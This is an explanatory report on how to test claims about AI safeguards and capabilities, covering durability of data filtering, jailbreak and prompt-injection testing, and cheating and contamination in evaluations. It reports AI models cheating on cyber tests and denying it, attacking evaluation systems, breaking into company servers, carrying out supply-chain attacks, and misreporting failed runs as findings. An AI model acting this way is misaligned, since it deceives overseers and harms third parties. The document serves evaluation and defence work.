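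The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run several thousand at little extra cost. The retraining by O'Brien's team used 34 hours of computing on high-end chips. An online forum essay, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps at about $200. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate about $50 for one run, because they take the 34 hours to cover all four runs.

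Data may be a bigger obstacle for attackers than computing power. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test questions and training texts they used had cost over $200,000 to create, and that truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble. Their attack used existing texts, so it shows what retraining can do once an attacker has the data.

Filtering also fails if the attacker supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both retraining and supplied text. The practical harm may be limited when the information is easy to find, since a person could read it without the model's help.

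Mild filtering of training data may have no visible effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without this reduction.

### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, studied data filtering in models that learn patterns in proteins rather than in text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some on data without viral proteins. In October 2026, AISI summed up the result as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

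Filtering made a bigger difference in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, models with and without filtering improved equally. But most of filtering's effect on viral proteins came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no effect. A filter that looks effective on average may therefore do little against the virus a tester is worried about.

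Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost rises with model size. The largest model had 4.6 times as many parameters as the next largest, and restoring its performance took roughly three to six times as much computing. The cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it to less than $8,000, which is less than 1% of the seven-figure budget in OpenAI's threat model.

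Most of the relevant protein data is public, so attackers would not face the data shortage that O'Brien and colleagues expect for text. Controlling access to the data might help, because the models learned little about one viral family from the others, but the protection would be incomplete. When Maiwald and colleagues retrained the largest filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, it regained 63% of the ability it had lost to predict mutations on one benchmark and 33% on another. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, from the Princeton research centre CITP, also reports that harmful knowledge may persist in filtered biological models and that common techniques can recover it.

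Attackers also need less skill than they used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person without biology expertise who used an AI coding agent to undo the filtering in Evo 2, an open model trained on genomes. It took one weekend, and the agent never refused. GovAI thinks the risk is probably low, because other public models already outperform Evo 2. But a threat model that assumed only specialists could do this would have been wrong.

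### A checklist for a durability claim

These cases suggest six questions to ask when a developer claims that a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights. The table applies them to the two filtering studies.

| Question | *Deep Ignorance* | Protein models |
|---|---|---|
| How much data did the attack use? | About 300 million tokens of specialist text | Up to about 1.3 billion tokens of protein sequences |
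| How many training steps? | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| How many settings and repeats? | Four retraining runs, using two methods | One retraining method, and one original training run per model |
| Did the testers try attacks without retraining? | Yes, and supplying the missing text worked | No |
| Did they check for damage to other abilities? | Yes, and found none on general tests | Yes, and found little |
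| Who ran the attacks? | The team that built the filter | The team that built the filter |

The amounts of data and training are useful only when compared with what an attacker could afford. Ten thousand training steps cost $200 or less, even though the number sounds large. A good claim therefore includes the dollar cost and whether that covers collecting the data.

The number of settings tested matters because attackers will keep trying until something works. Testers should report how many settings they tried, the worst and average results, and any setting that broke the safeguard. The TAR paper did report that one common retraining method largely defeated its safeguard, but Qi and colleagues note that the paper's claims did not emphasise this.

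The last question in the table is about incentives. People who design a safeguard want it to survive, so they may stop after trying a reasonable range of attacks. A tester who earns money or recognition by breaking it has a reason to continue. Designers can still produce honest and damaging results, as Maiwald and colleagues did, but a claim of durability is stronger if someone who would have gained from breaking the safeguard tried hard and failed.

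A claim about *Deep Ignorance* in the style of a safe's rating might read:

The filter resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of specialist text, in four runs using two methods. If the attacker already has the text, the computing for an attack of this size costs $200 or less. The filter does not protect against someone who puts the missing information in the prompt.

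## Testing safeguards with attackers who adapt

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, an attacker has to get past its safeguards by sending it requests. Researchers call a successful attack of this kind a jailbreak. The simplest test is to send the model a fixed list of harmful prompts and count the refusals, but this usually makes the safeguards look stronger than they are.

If developers train a model against a known list of test prompts, it may learn to refuse those prompts and close copies of them without getting much better at refusing other requests for the same information. Real attackers also change a refused request and try again, whereas a tester with a fixed list moves on to the next prompt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-tested published defences and found that stronger adaptive attacks got past them.

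A test can imitate an attacker who adapts by having a second model play the user. Anthropic recommended this in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard. The second model reads each answer before it writes the next message, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

### Six choices to make before the test

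An adaptive test has more conditions to set than a list of prompts does. The evaluator should set them in advance, because an evaluator who has seen the results can choose conditions that give a convenient answer.

The evaluator first decides how skilled the attacker should be, based on the threat model. A beginner who copies attacks from a forum will get different results than a specialist with years of practice.

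Attackers also differ in access, meaning what they can see and use. A member of the public sees little more than the model's replies. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), many internal testers could also read the model's private reasoning and the policies behind its safeguards, and outside testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. This extra access makes jailbreaks easier to find, so these testers' failure to find one is more reassuring than the public's.

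A test needs to limit both the number of separate attempts and the number of messages within each attempt. In one of its adaptive tests, OpenAI gives the attacker n attempts and counts the model as successful only if it gives no harmful help in any of them. The model's score can therefore only stay the same or fall as n grows.

A successful attack could mean one that gets a single harmful answer, a universal jailbreak that unlocks most requests in a domain, or one that gets enough help to finish a harmful project. The same safeguards may fail by the first definition and hold by the last. An attack may also confuse the model so much that its answers are useless, so OpenAI measures how well a model still performs under a jailbreak before rating how serious the jailbreak is.

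The time limit on a test can decide its result. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at AISI, reports a 100% success rate across the systems tested, but the attacks took very different amounts of time. Over six months, the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. A one-hour test would have found no jailbreak for the later models.

The last choice is when to stop. Stopping at the first success saves money but doesn't show how many other attacks would work. A team that finds nothing should stop only after using up a budget set in advance. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the safeguards held or the testers gave up early.

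### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built attacks by combining 67 techniques, most adapted from public sources. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced tester against each of four leading models. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

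An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more domains. Running every attack on every request would have taken too many resources, so the team first tested each attack on 8 requests per domain. Only attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed this second stage went on to the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
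|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The attacker's skill made a large difference. About 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share rose from about 2% to 46%. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any model, so an attacker who tailored them might find even more universal jailbreaks.

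A dollar figure is easier than a success rate to compare with a threat model. Suppose the attacker in the threat model has $1,000 to spend on finding a jailbreak. Against this kind of attack, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would have no safety margin, while the other two models would have a margin of at least $13,200.

The price depends heavily on how the tester calculates it. The $58 is the total cost of the random search on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives a price of $24 for the cyber domain alone. Timm and colleagues' more detailed estimate, which allows for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable, is $206. An attacker who skipped the screening and tested every candidate in full would pay $954. The highest price is about 40 times the lowest, for the same model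 and domain.

All these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and none includes wages, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions in their detailed estimate, Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Timm and colleagues calculated the $14,200 lower bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the number of attacks that failed. It is the same for both models, so it can't show which has the stronger safeguards. It also applies only to attacks built from these 67 techniques and fixed in advance. They left out methods that query a model repeatedly and adjust to its responses, because such searches are expensive to run across so many requests, but they note that these methods can be particularly effective against the strongest models. An adaptive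 attacker might break Claude Fable 5 for less than $14,200, or might spend far more and still fail.

In this respect the leaderboard is more like a very large fixed list of attacks than an adaptive test. FAR.AI also shared its unredacted findings with the developers so they could fix the weaknesses. That is good for safety, but a later model may resist these attacks without being any better at resisting others.

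One overall price can also hide differences between domains. The announcement says that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 worked in every domain, but the full report records no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. However, the report's automated judge missed a third of the successful biology attacks in a sample that people checked. Among the expert attacks, the older Grok 4.3 had 10 universal jailbreaks in biology and Grok 4.5 had none. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had a similar number to Grok 4.3 or more.

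A tester also cannot infer the strength of a model's safeguards from its general ability. F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, reports that recent flagship models score between roughly 38% and 53% on average performance, while their security scores range from 16 for Grok 4.3 to 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. Davies found that general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

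### Single prompts and conversations

In May 2026 Cisco compared the success rates of two ways of attacking 15 closed models. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that the company used about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker adapts over several messages. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that the judge counted as successful.

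Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% with single prompts to 73% in conversations. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude models all had rates in the low single digits with single prompts, but in conversations GPT-5.4's rate rose to nearly 25% and the Claude models' rates to between 11% and 16%. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt results might have thought GPT-5.4 and the Claude models were equally safe.

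Amazon's three Nova models showed the opposite pattern. Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate with single prompts but the lowest rate of all 15 models in conversations, at about 8%. Attackers who can hold a conversation should do at least as well as those limited to single prompts, because they can open with a single prompt that works. The test conversations therefore probably left out some of the prompts that were most effective against Nova. Since a real attacker can use either approach, a safety claim should rest on the higher of the two rates.

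A single setting also changed one result by more than 40 points. Grok 4.1 Fast had the study's highest rate, 88%, with its reasoning mode off, which is the default. Turning it on cut the rate roughly in half. Cisco's researchers found no sign of this difference in any public benchmark or model documentation they reviewed. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 at its highest reasoning level, which generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the price for Grok 4.5 might be even lower at other levels.

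Cisco sells security products, so it gains if customers decide that models need more protection. The most common failures with single prompts involved hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models would help with weapons. The rates are also for models without the extra filters that companies often add. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's research on AI threats, told Help Net Security that such filters reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

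### Astra's refusal rate

OpenAI measured its published refusal rates for cyber jailbreaks, 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on a fixed set of prompts. According to OpenAI's system card, attacker models wrote these prompts to get past earlier GPT models.

This choice of prompts makes the improvement look larger than it is. Suppose two models each resist 90% of attacks but fail on different ones. If a tester collects only attacks that beat the first model and tries them on both, the first will resist none and the second may resist about 90%. OpenAI says it expects lower scores for the older models for this reason.

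There is still good evidence that Astra is more robust. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, although separate scores for the two halves would make this evidence more convincing. Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that were quite different from those used in its training.

OpenAI ran the prompts without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public version, so the remaining 8.5% got past one layer of the defence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 34.

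But 8.5% is an average over many prompts, and how much it matters depends on which prompts succeed. For example, a test might pair each of 20 attacks with each of 20 harmful requests, and 34 of the 400 resulting prompts might succeed. If one attack works on all 20 requests, an attacker who finds it has a universal jailbreak they can reuse. If the 34 successes instead come from two fairly mild requests that the model will answer in almost any form, none of the attacks work on the other 18 requests. The refusal rate is 91.5% in both cases, but a developer could distinguish them by publishing the success rate of the best single attack across all requests.

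A refusal rate can also rise because a model has become less willing to help anyone. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, refused 87.5% of the cyber prompts, while GPT-6 Sol refused 79.8%. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A test of safeguards should therefore include harmless requests. SecureBio included them when it tested Astra on biology with the safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

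### Results within 15 attacks

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, provides an example of how to report repeated attempts. It reports how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Its tests cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. The victim is usually the user, so the results don't measure whether a model will help a user who wants to cause harm.

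According to the system card, Gray Swan estimated that attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also failed to refuse 8.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, but the match is a coincidence and the two figures measure different things. If attempts are independent, an 8.5% chance of success within 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.6% per attempt, while an 8.5% chance per attempt would become 74% within 15.

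In December 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker of such results. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. If the attacks were independent, a model that resisted about five in six attacks in a single-attempt test would do roughly that badly over 15.

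These scores can be compared with Astra's 8.5% only if Gray Swan used the same scenarios and attacks for both. The good result for Gemini 4 doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the models and the kinds of attack are different. On misuse, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological requests weaken under sustained pressure. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it has also worked with OpenAI and Nvidia, whose models it tests.

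### Layered safeguards and account bans

Developers can reply that tests of prompts leave out much of what an attacker would face. OpenAI expects that someone trying to cause biological harm would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many stages. If so, getting one harmful answer would matter less than being able to keep getting such answers.

Astra's trained refusals are its first layer of defence, and later layers can still stop an attacker who gets past them. Classifiers look for dangerous topics in the conversation and, for some higher-risk uses, in the model's internal activity. A second model reviews what they flag and can block the answer. OpenAI may also apply stricter refusals to a suspicious account, suspend it or ban it.

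FAR.AI's results give some support to this argument. Its tests ran through the companies' public interfaces, where outer filters can block a request before the model answers. Without any jailbreak, those filters stopped every harmful request to Claude Fable 5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's filters stopped nearly all biology requests but none about explosives or cyber attacks, and FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for Gemini in explosives and cyber attacks but not in biology. But outer filters can't be the whole explanation, because they stopped very few of the chemistry requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model still withstood every chemistry attack.

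OpenAI tested Astra with several layers of safeguards working together. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover how many forbidden requests an attack unlocks and how well the model then performs. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and the company put fixes in place.

One measured part of OpenAI's automated testing used about 200,000 hours of processing on high-end chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost $400,000, or 28 times FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Few criminals could afford this or obtain the inside access that OpenAI's testers had. But the testing found jailbreaks that a $14,200 test might well have missed.

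Bans can add to the cost in a way that FAR.AI's prices don't capture. Its random search tried about 16 attacks on Grok 4.5 for every universal jailbreak it found. Each attack faced 40 requests in the first round of screening, so an attacker copying the method would send more than 600 harmful requests. The expected cost of replacing banned accounts is:

> number of requests × chance of a ban per request × cost of a new account

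If 1 request in 100 led to a ban and a new account cost $50, the bans would add about $320 to the original $58. If 1 request in 10 led to a ban, the bans would add about $3,200. The protection therefore depends on how quickly the developer notices misuse and how hard it is to open another account. Identity checks might help more than a better filter if attackers can replace an account in minutes.

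An attacker also risks a ban while using a jailbreak. Suppose a project needs 50 harmful answers and each request carries a 5% chance of a ban. The attacker would have an 8% chance of finishing on the first account, but on average would finish after losing only two or three accounts. Developers may also discover the jailbreak and fix it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them.

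However, a ban at one company doesn't stop an attacker from going to another. If Grok 4.5 can give the same dangerous help as Claude Fable 5, strong safeguards on Fable do little to reduce the overall risk. A ban is most valuable when the model can do something that more weakly protected models cannot.

A test could include all this by giving the attackers a project instead of a list of requests. Experts would design a harmless substitute for a dangerous project. The substitute would need similar help at several stages, and the developer would set its safeguards to treat it as forbidden. The attackers would get ordinary accounts and a fixed budget, which would also cover replacement accounts. They would have perhaps four weeks, since some account reviews happen after the conversation has ended.

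A few people at the developer would have to approve the test and make sure it stayed legal, but the staff who review accounts shouldn't know about it. If they did, they might watch the testers more closely than they would a real attacker. The evaluator would record every block, ban and fix, and the hours each tester worked. Some testers should use accounts that are exempt from bans, so the evaluator can see how much protection the bans add.

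The result might read: "Two of 12 skilled testers completed the project within four weeks and $5,000, losing nine accounts between them. When accounts were not banned, seven of 12 completed it." A developer could compare those figures with its threat model, and a critic could argue about whether real attackers would have more money, more time or a cheaper supply of accounts.

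## Checking that a high score reflects real ability

Testers look for ways to raise a model's score when a developer claims the model is weak or well guarded, but to check a claim that it is strong, they look for reasons the score might exceed its ability. An inflated score can lead a company to give a model work it cannot do, or make one model seem better than another when it isn't.

The checks are listed roughly in order of increasing effort. The tester reads the transcripts of successful runs, looks for cheating, rebuilds the test with new items, changes details that shouldn't matter, regrades the work by hand and, where the system faces opponents, trains an opponent to beat it.

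### Reading the successful runs

A transcript records what the model wrote and did during a run. A tester who suspects that a score is too high should read the transcripts of successful runs and check how the model arrived at the decisive step. For example, a cyber challenge may require the model to find a hidden password by exploiting a flaw. If the model instead finds the password in a file that the evaluator left behind by mistake, the run counts as a success but gives no evidence that the model can exploit the flaw.

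Long runs produce more text than anyone can read in full. AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps testers follow an agent's work and decide which parts to investigate. The tester can read a random sample of successes, plus any that look odd, such as a very hard task that the model solved with unusually few tokens. If 3 of 30 randomly chosen successes are improper, around 20 of 200 probably are, and the tester should go through the rest.

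### Cheating in cyber evaluations

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, examines cheating in the institute's own cyber tests. It defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In these tests, models are supposed to hack an assigned target but are not allowed to attack the machine that runs the test.

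AISI used a language model as a monitor to read each full run and label any cheating. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had already found. Because the monitor can still miss cases, AISI treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds.

All five models attempted to cheat without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts. GPT-5.4 cheated most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 12.6%, GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview at 7.8%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software for leaked answers.

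Two easier ways of detecting cheating, asking the models and reading their written reasoning, worked badly. When AISI asked whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of an unauthorised action, and Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

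AISI did not publish scores with and without the cheating, so the study doesn't show how much cheating would have raised them. AISI says its staff check transcripts by hand for every capability result it publishes and, as far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in those results. If a model cheats in 12.6% of runs and the evaluator wrongly counts all of them as successes, a simple success rate would be at most 12.6 percentage points too high. The effect would be smaller if many cheating attempts failed, but larger if the monitor missed a lot of cheating.

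Cheating can distort other statistics much more. METR had this problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks, here the length of task that the model completes half the time. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
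|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This was sensible, but cheating could have inflated those benchmark scores too.

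If a model cheated on a task, its score is not evidence that it has the skill being tested, though it may still have it. To find out, the evaluator has to close the shortcut and run the task again. The new instructions should say clearly that the shortcut is not allowed, since METR believes that a task's wording affects how often models cheat.

An evaluator can also plant impossible tasks, because any success on one must be false. AISI once did this by accident. A model that faced a misconfigured, unsolvable challenge wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. OpenAI has since built a test that deliberately gives models very hard or impossible cyber tasks and checks whether they attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half of the tests (OpenAI has published figures of 56% and 48%), while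 GPT-6 Astra never did. But a model that behaves well on one such test may not do so on others. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install, more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models had.

Cheating on a benchmark is sometimes evidence of a dangerous ability. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards searched for the solutions to a benchmark. They exploited previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions and broke into servers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A score obtained this way wouldn't measure ability on the benchmark's tasks, but the break-ins are better evidence of hacking ability than most benchmark scores. An evaluator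 who simply deleted those runs would lose the most important finding.

### Fresh items and ExploitBench

A model can also score well because its training data included the test items or published solutions to them. Evaluators call this contamination. Transcripts may not reveal it, because a model can use a remembered answer without breaking any rule. Evaluators usually check for contamination by writing new items of the same kind, based on material that appeared after the model's training.

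OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working exploits, and Astra got a perfect score. "Due to contamination concerns", as OpenAI put it, the company then built a version from 20 serious vulnerabilities disclosed more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives both sets of scores:

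| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100.0% | 78.5% |
| Version from June–August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

A drop of 61 points doesn't by itself show that Astra had memorised the older exploits, because the new items may be harder. OpenAI notes that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may not allow the kind of takeover that the test requires, so nobody may be able to score 100%. If six were impossible, for example, the highest possible score would be 70%, and Astra would have achieved a little over half of that.

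Sol's drop doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict that an older model would drop too. Its 5.5% is also partly due to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and it scored 11.5% when OpenAI ran it with fewer limits. Astra leads by 27.5 to 33.5 points on the new set, depending on which Sol score is used. The lead was 21.5 points on the original test, though Astra had the maximum score there. The new results still support the claim that Astra is better than Sol at this work.

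One way to separate memory from difficulty is to have security experts work on a sample from both sets, without knowing which set each item came from or how the models did on it. If the newer items take the experts much longer, or if they conclude that some are impossible, difficulty explains at least part of the drop. The evaluator could then compare old and new items that took the experts about equally long. Any remaining gap in the models' scores would point to memory.

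Another approach is to test a model that finished training before the older vulnerabilities became public, so that both sets are new to it. If it does equally well on both, they are probably about equally hard. The difficulty is finding a model that is old enough but can still solve some of the items, since two scores near zero would not show whether one set is harder.

Transcripts could also help show whether a model remembered an exploit or worked it out. A model working from memory might write a nearly complete exploit before it has examined the code. Otherwise, it has to form guesses, test them and recover from errors.

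During the fresh test, Astra discovered and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had previously reported, so some of its ability clearly isn't memory. These finds complicate the scoring because the task was to exploit particular known flaws. A run that succeeds through a different flaw is weak evidence of skill at the assigned task, though the skill it suggests at finding new flaws is alarming. Astra had a similar lead over Sol in Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges on real systems, solving 86 of 226 while Sol solved 34.

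Which ExploitBench score matters more depends on the threat model. The 39.0% is a better guide to how the model would do against a browser flaw disclosed last week. The 100% is still relevant for attacks on companies that haven't installed updates for a year, because an exploit the model remembers works as well there as one it invents.

### Changing details that should not matter

Writing fresh items is slow, and new material soon ends up in training data. A faster check is to change an item's surface details while keeping its difficulty the same. The tester might rename the functions and reorder unrelated parts of the file in a programming task, change the numbers in a mathematics problem, or rename the company and its machines in a cyber range.

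The comparison works best when the tester pairs each original task with its altered version. Suppose a model solves 32 of 40 original tasks but only 20 of the altered versions, so its score falls from 80% to 50% even though both sets call for the same skills. The tester should then look at the tasks that the model solved only in their original form and check whether it gave the original answer to the altered version, since that mistake is hard to explain except by memorization.

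The tester also has to show that the changes don't affect the task's difficulty. Different numbers can make a calculation messier, and small edits to a program can disturb the exact memory layout that an exploit may depend on. If people who have never seen either version do equally well on both, the changes probably didn't make the task harder or easier.

Larger changes test how far a result extends beyond its original setting. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* compares models' success at attacking and repairing software in five environments. Four are based on flaws that its researchers investigated, and the fifth on a specially constructed variant of a protocol. Whether models did better at attack or repair varied by environment, so a claim that AI favours attackers, or defenders, may not hold from one piece of software to another.

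### Grading the work by hand

Many benchmarks use only tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Real work often can't be graded this way. A human grader can judge whether a report is clear or an experiment makes sense, and can notice when an answer follows the instructions literally but would be useless.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results against the rubric it would use for an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to hand the task over to the model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November results. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.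 None of the six models tested met the employee standard.

The leading models in October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call that score a failed task, because Epoch would reject or send back work of that quality from a person. They add that the models may be meeting the easier items on the rubric. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An automatic check that only confirmed the experiment ran and produced a report might have passed this work.

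Gaps between rubric scores can also understate differences in usefulness. Suppose work is acceptable only if it meets all ten items on a rubric, and a model's chance of meeting each item is independent of the others. A model that meets 65% of items would produce acceptable work about 1% of the time, and one that meets 82% would do so about 14% of the time. A 17-point gap can therefore separate a model that is nearly useless without supervision from one that sometimes succeeds, though these figures are only illustrative because real rubric items are not independent.

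The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by grading whole projects. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's and count it only if it is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test was released. The newer models also had better scaffolds, which may explain some of the increase.

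Models could tie on an index and differ on Epoch's tasks for at least two reasons. First, an index can hide opposite strengths by averaging them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows this for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering. Second, Epoch's tasks may happen to suit Claude models. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of 206 realistic tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, though they rated it poorly at software engineering. Epoch's result is good evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at Epoch's kind of work, but much weaker evidence that it is better at office work in general.

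Epoch also removes tasks from the test once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work models can do, and averages from different months may not be comparable.

People grading by hand may be harsher or more lenient than usual if they know that a model produced the work. To reduce this bias, the evaluator can remove labels that identify who produced each piece, mix in work by people, and have two graders mark a sample independently. Replacing the graders with a model brings back some of the original problem, since Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

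### Programs that beat a superhuman Go player

All these checks estimate how well a system does on ordinary tasks, but some systems also have to cope with people looking for their weaknesses. The best-known test of whether a system can do this comes from the board game Go. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program, and far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it.

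KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

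The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without searching ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under KataGo's computer scoring rules. Because these wins could be seen as a technicality, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing at the wrong time, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a second adversary against the patched version, and it found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The table shows how often the adversary won as KataGo searched more positions before each move:

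| KataGo's search per move (positions, roughly) | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
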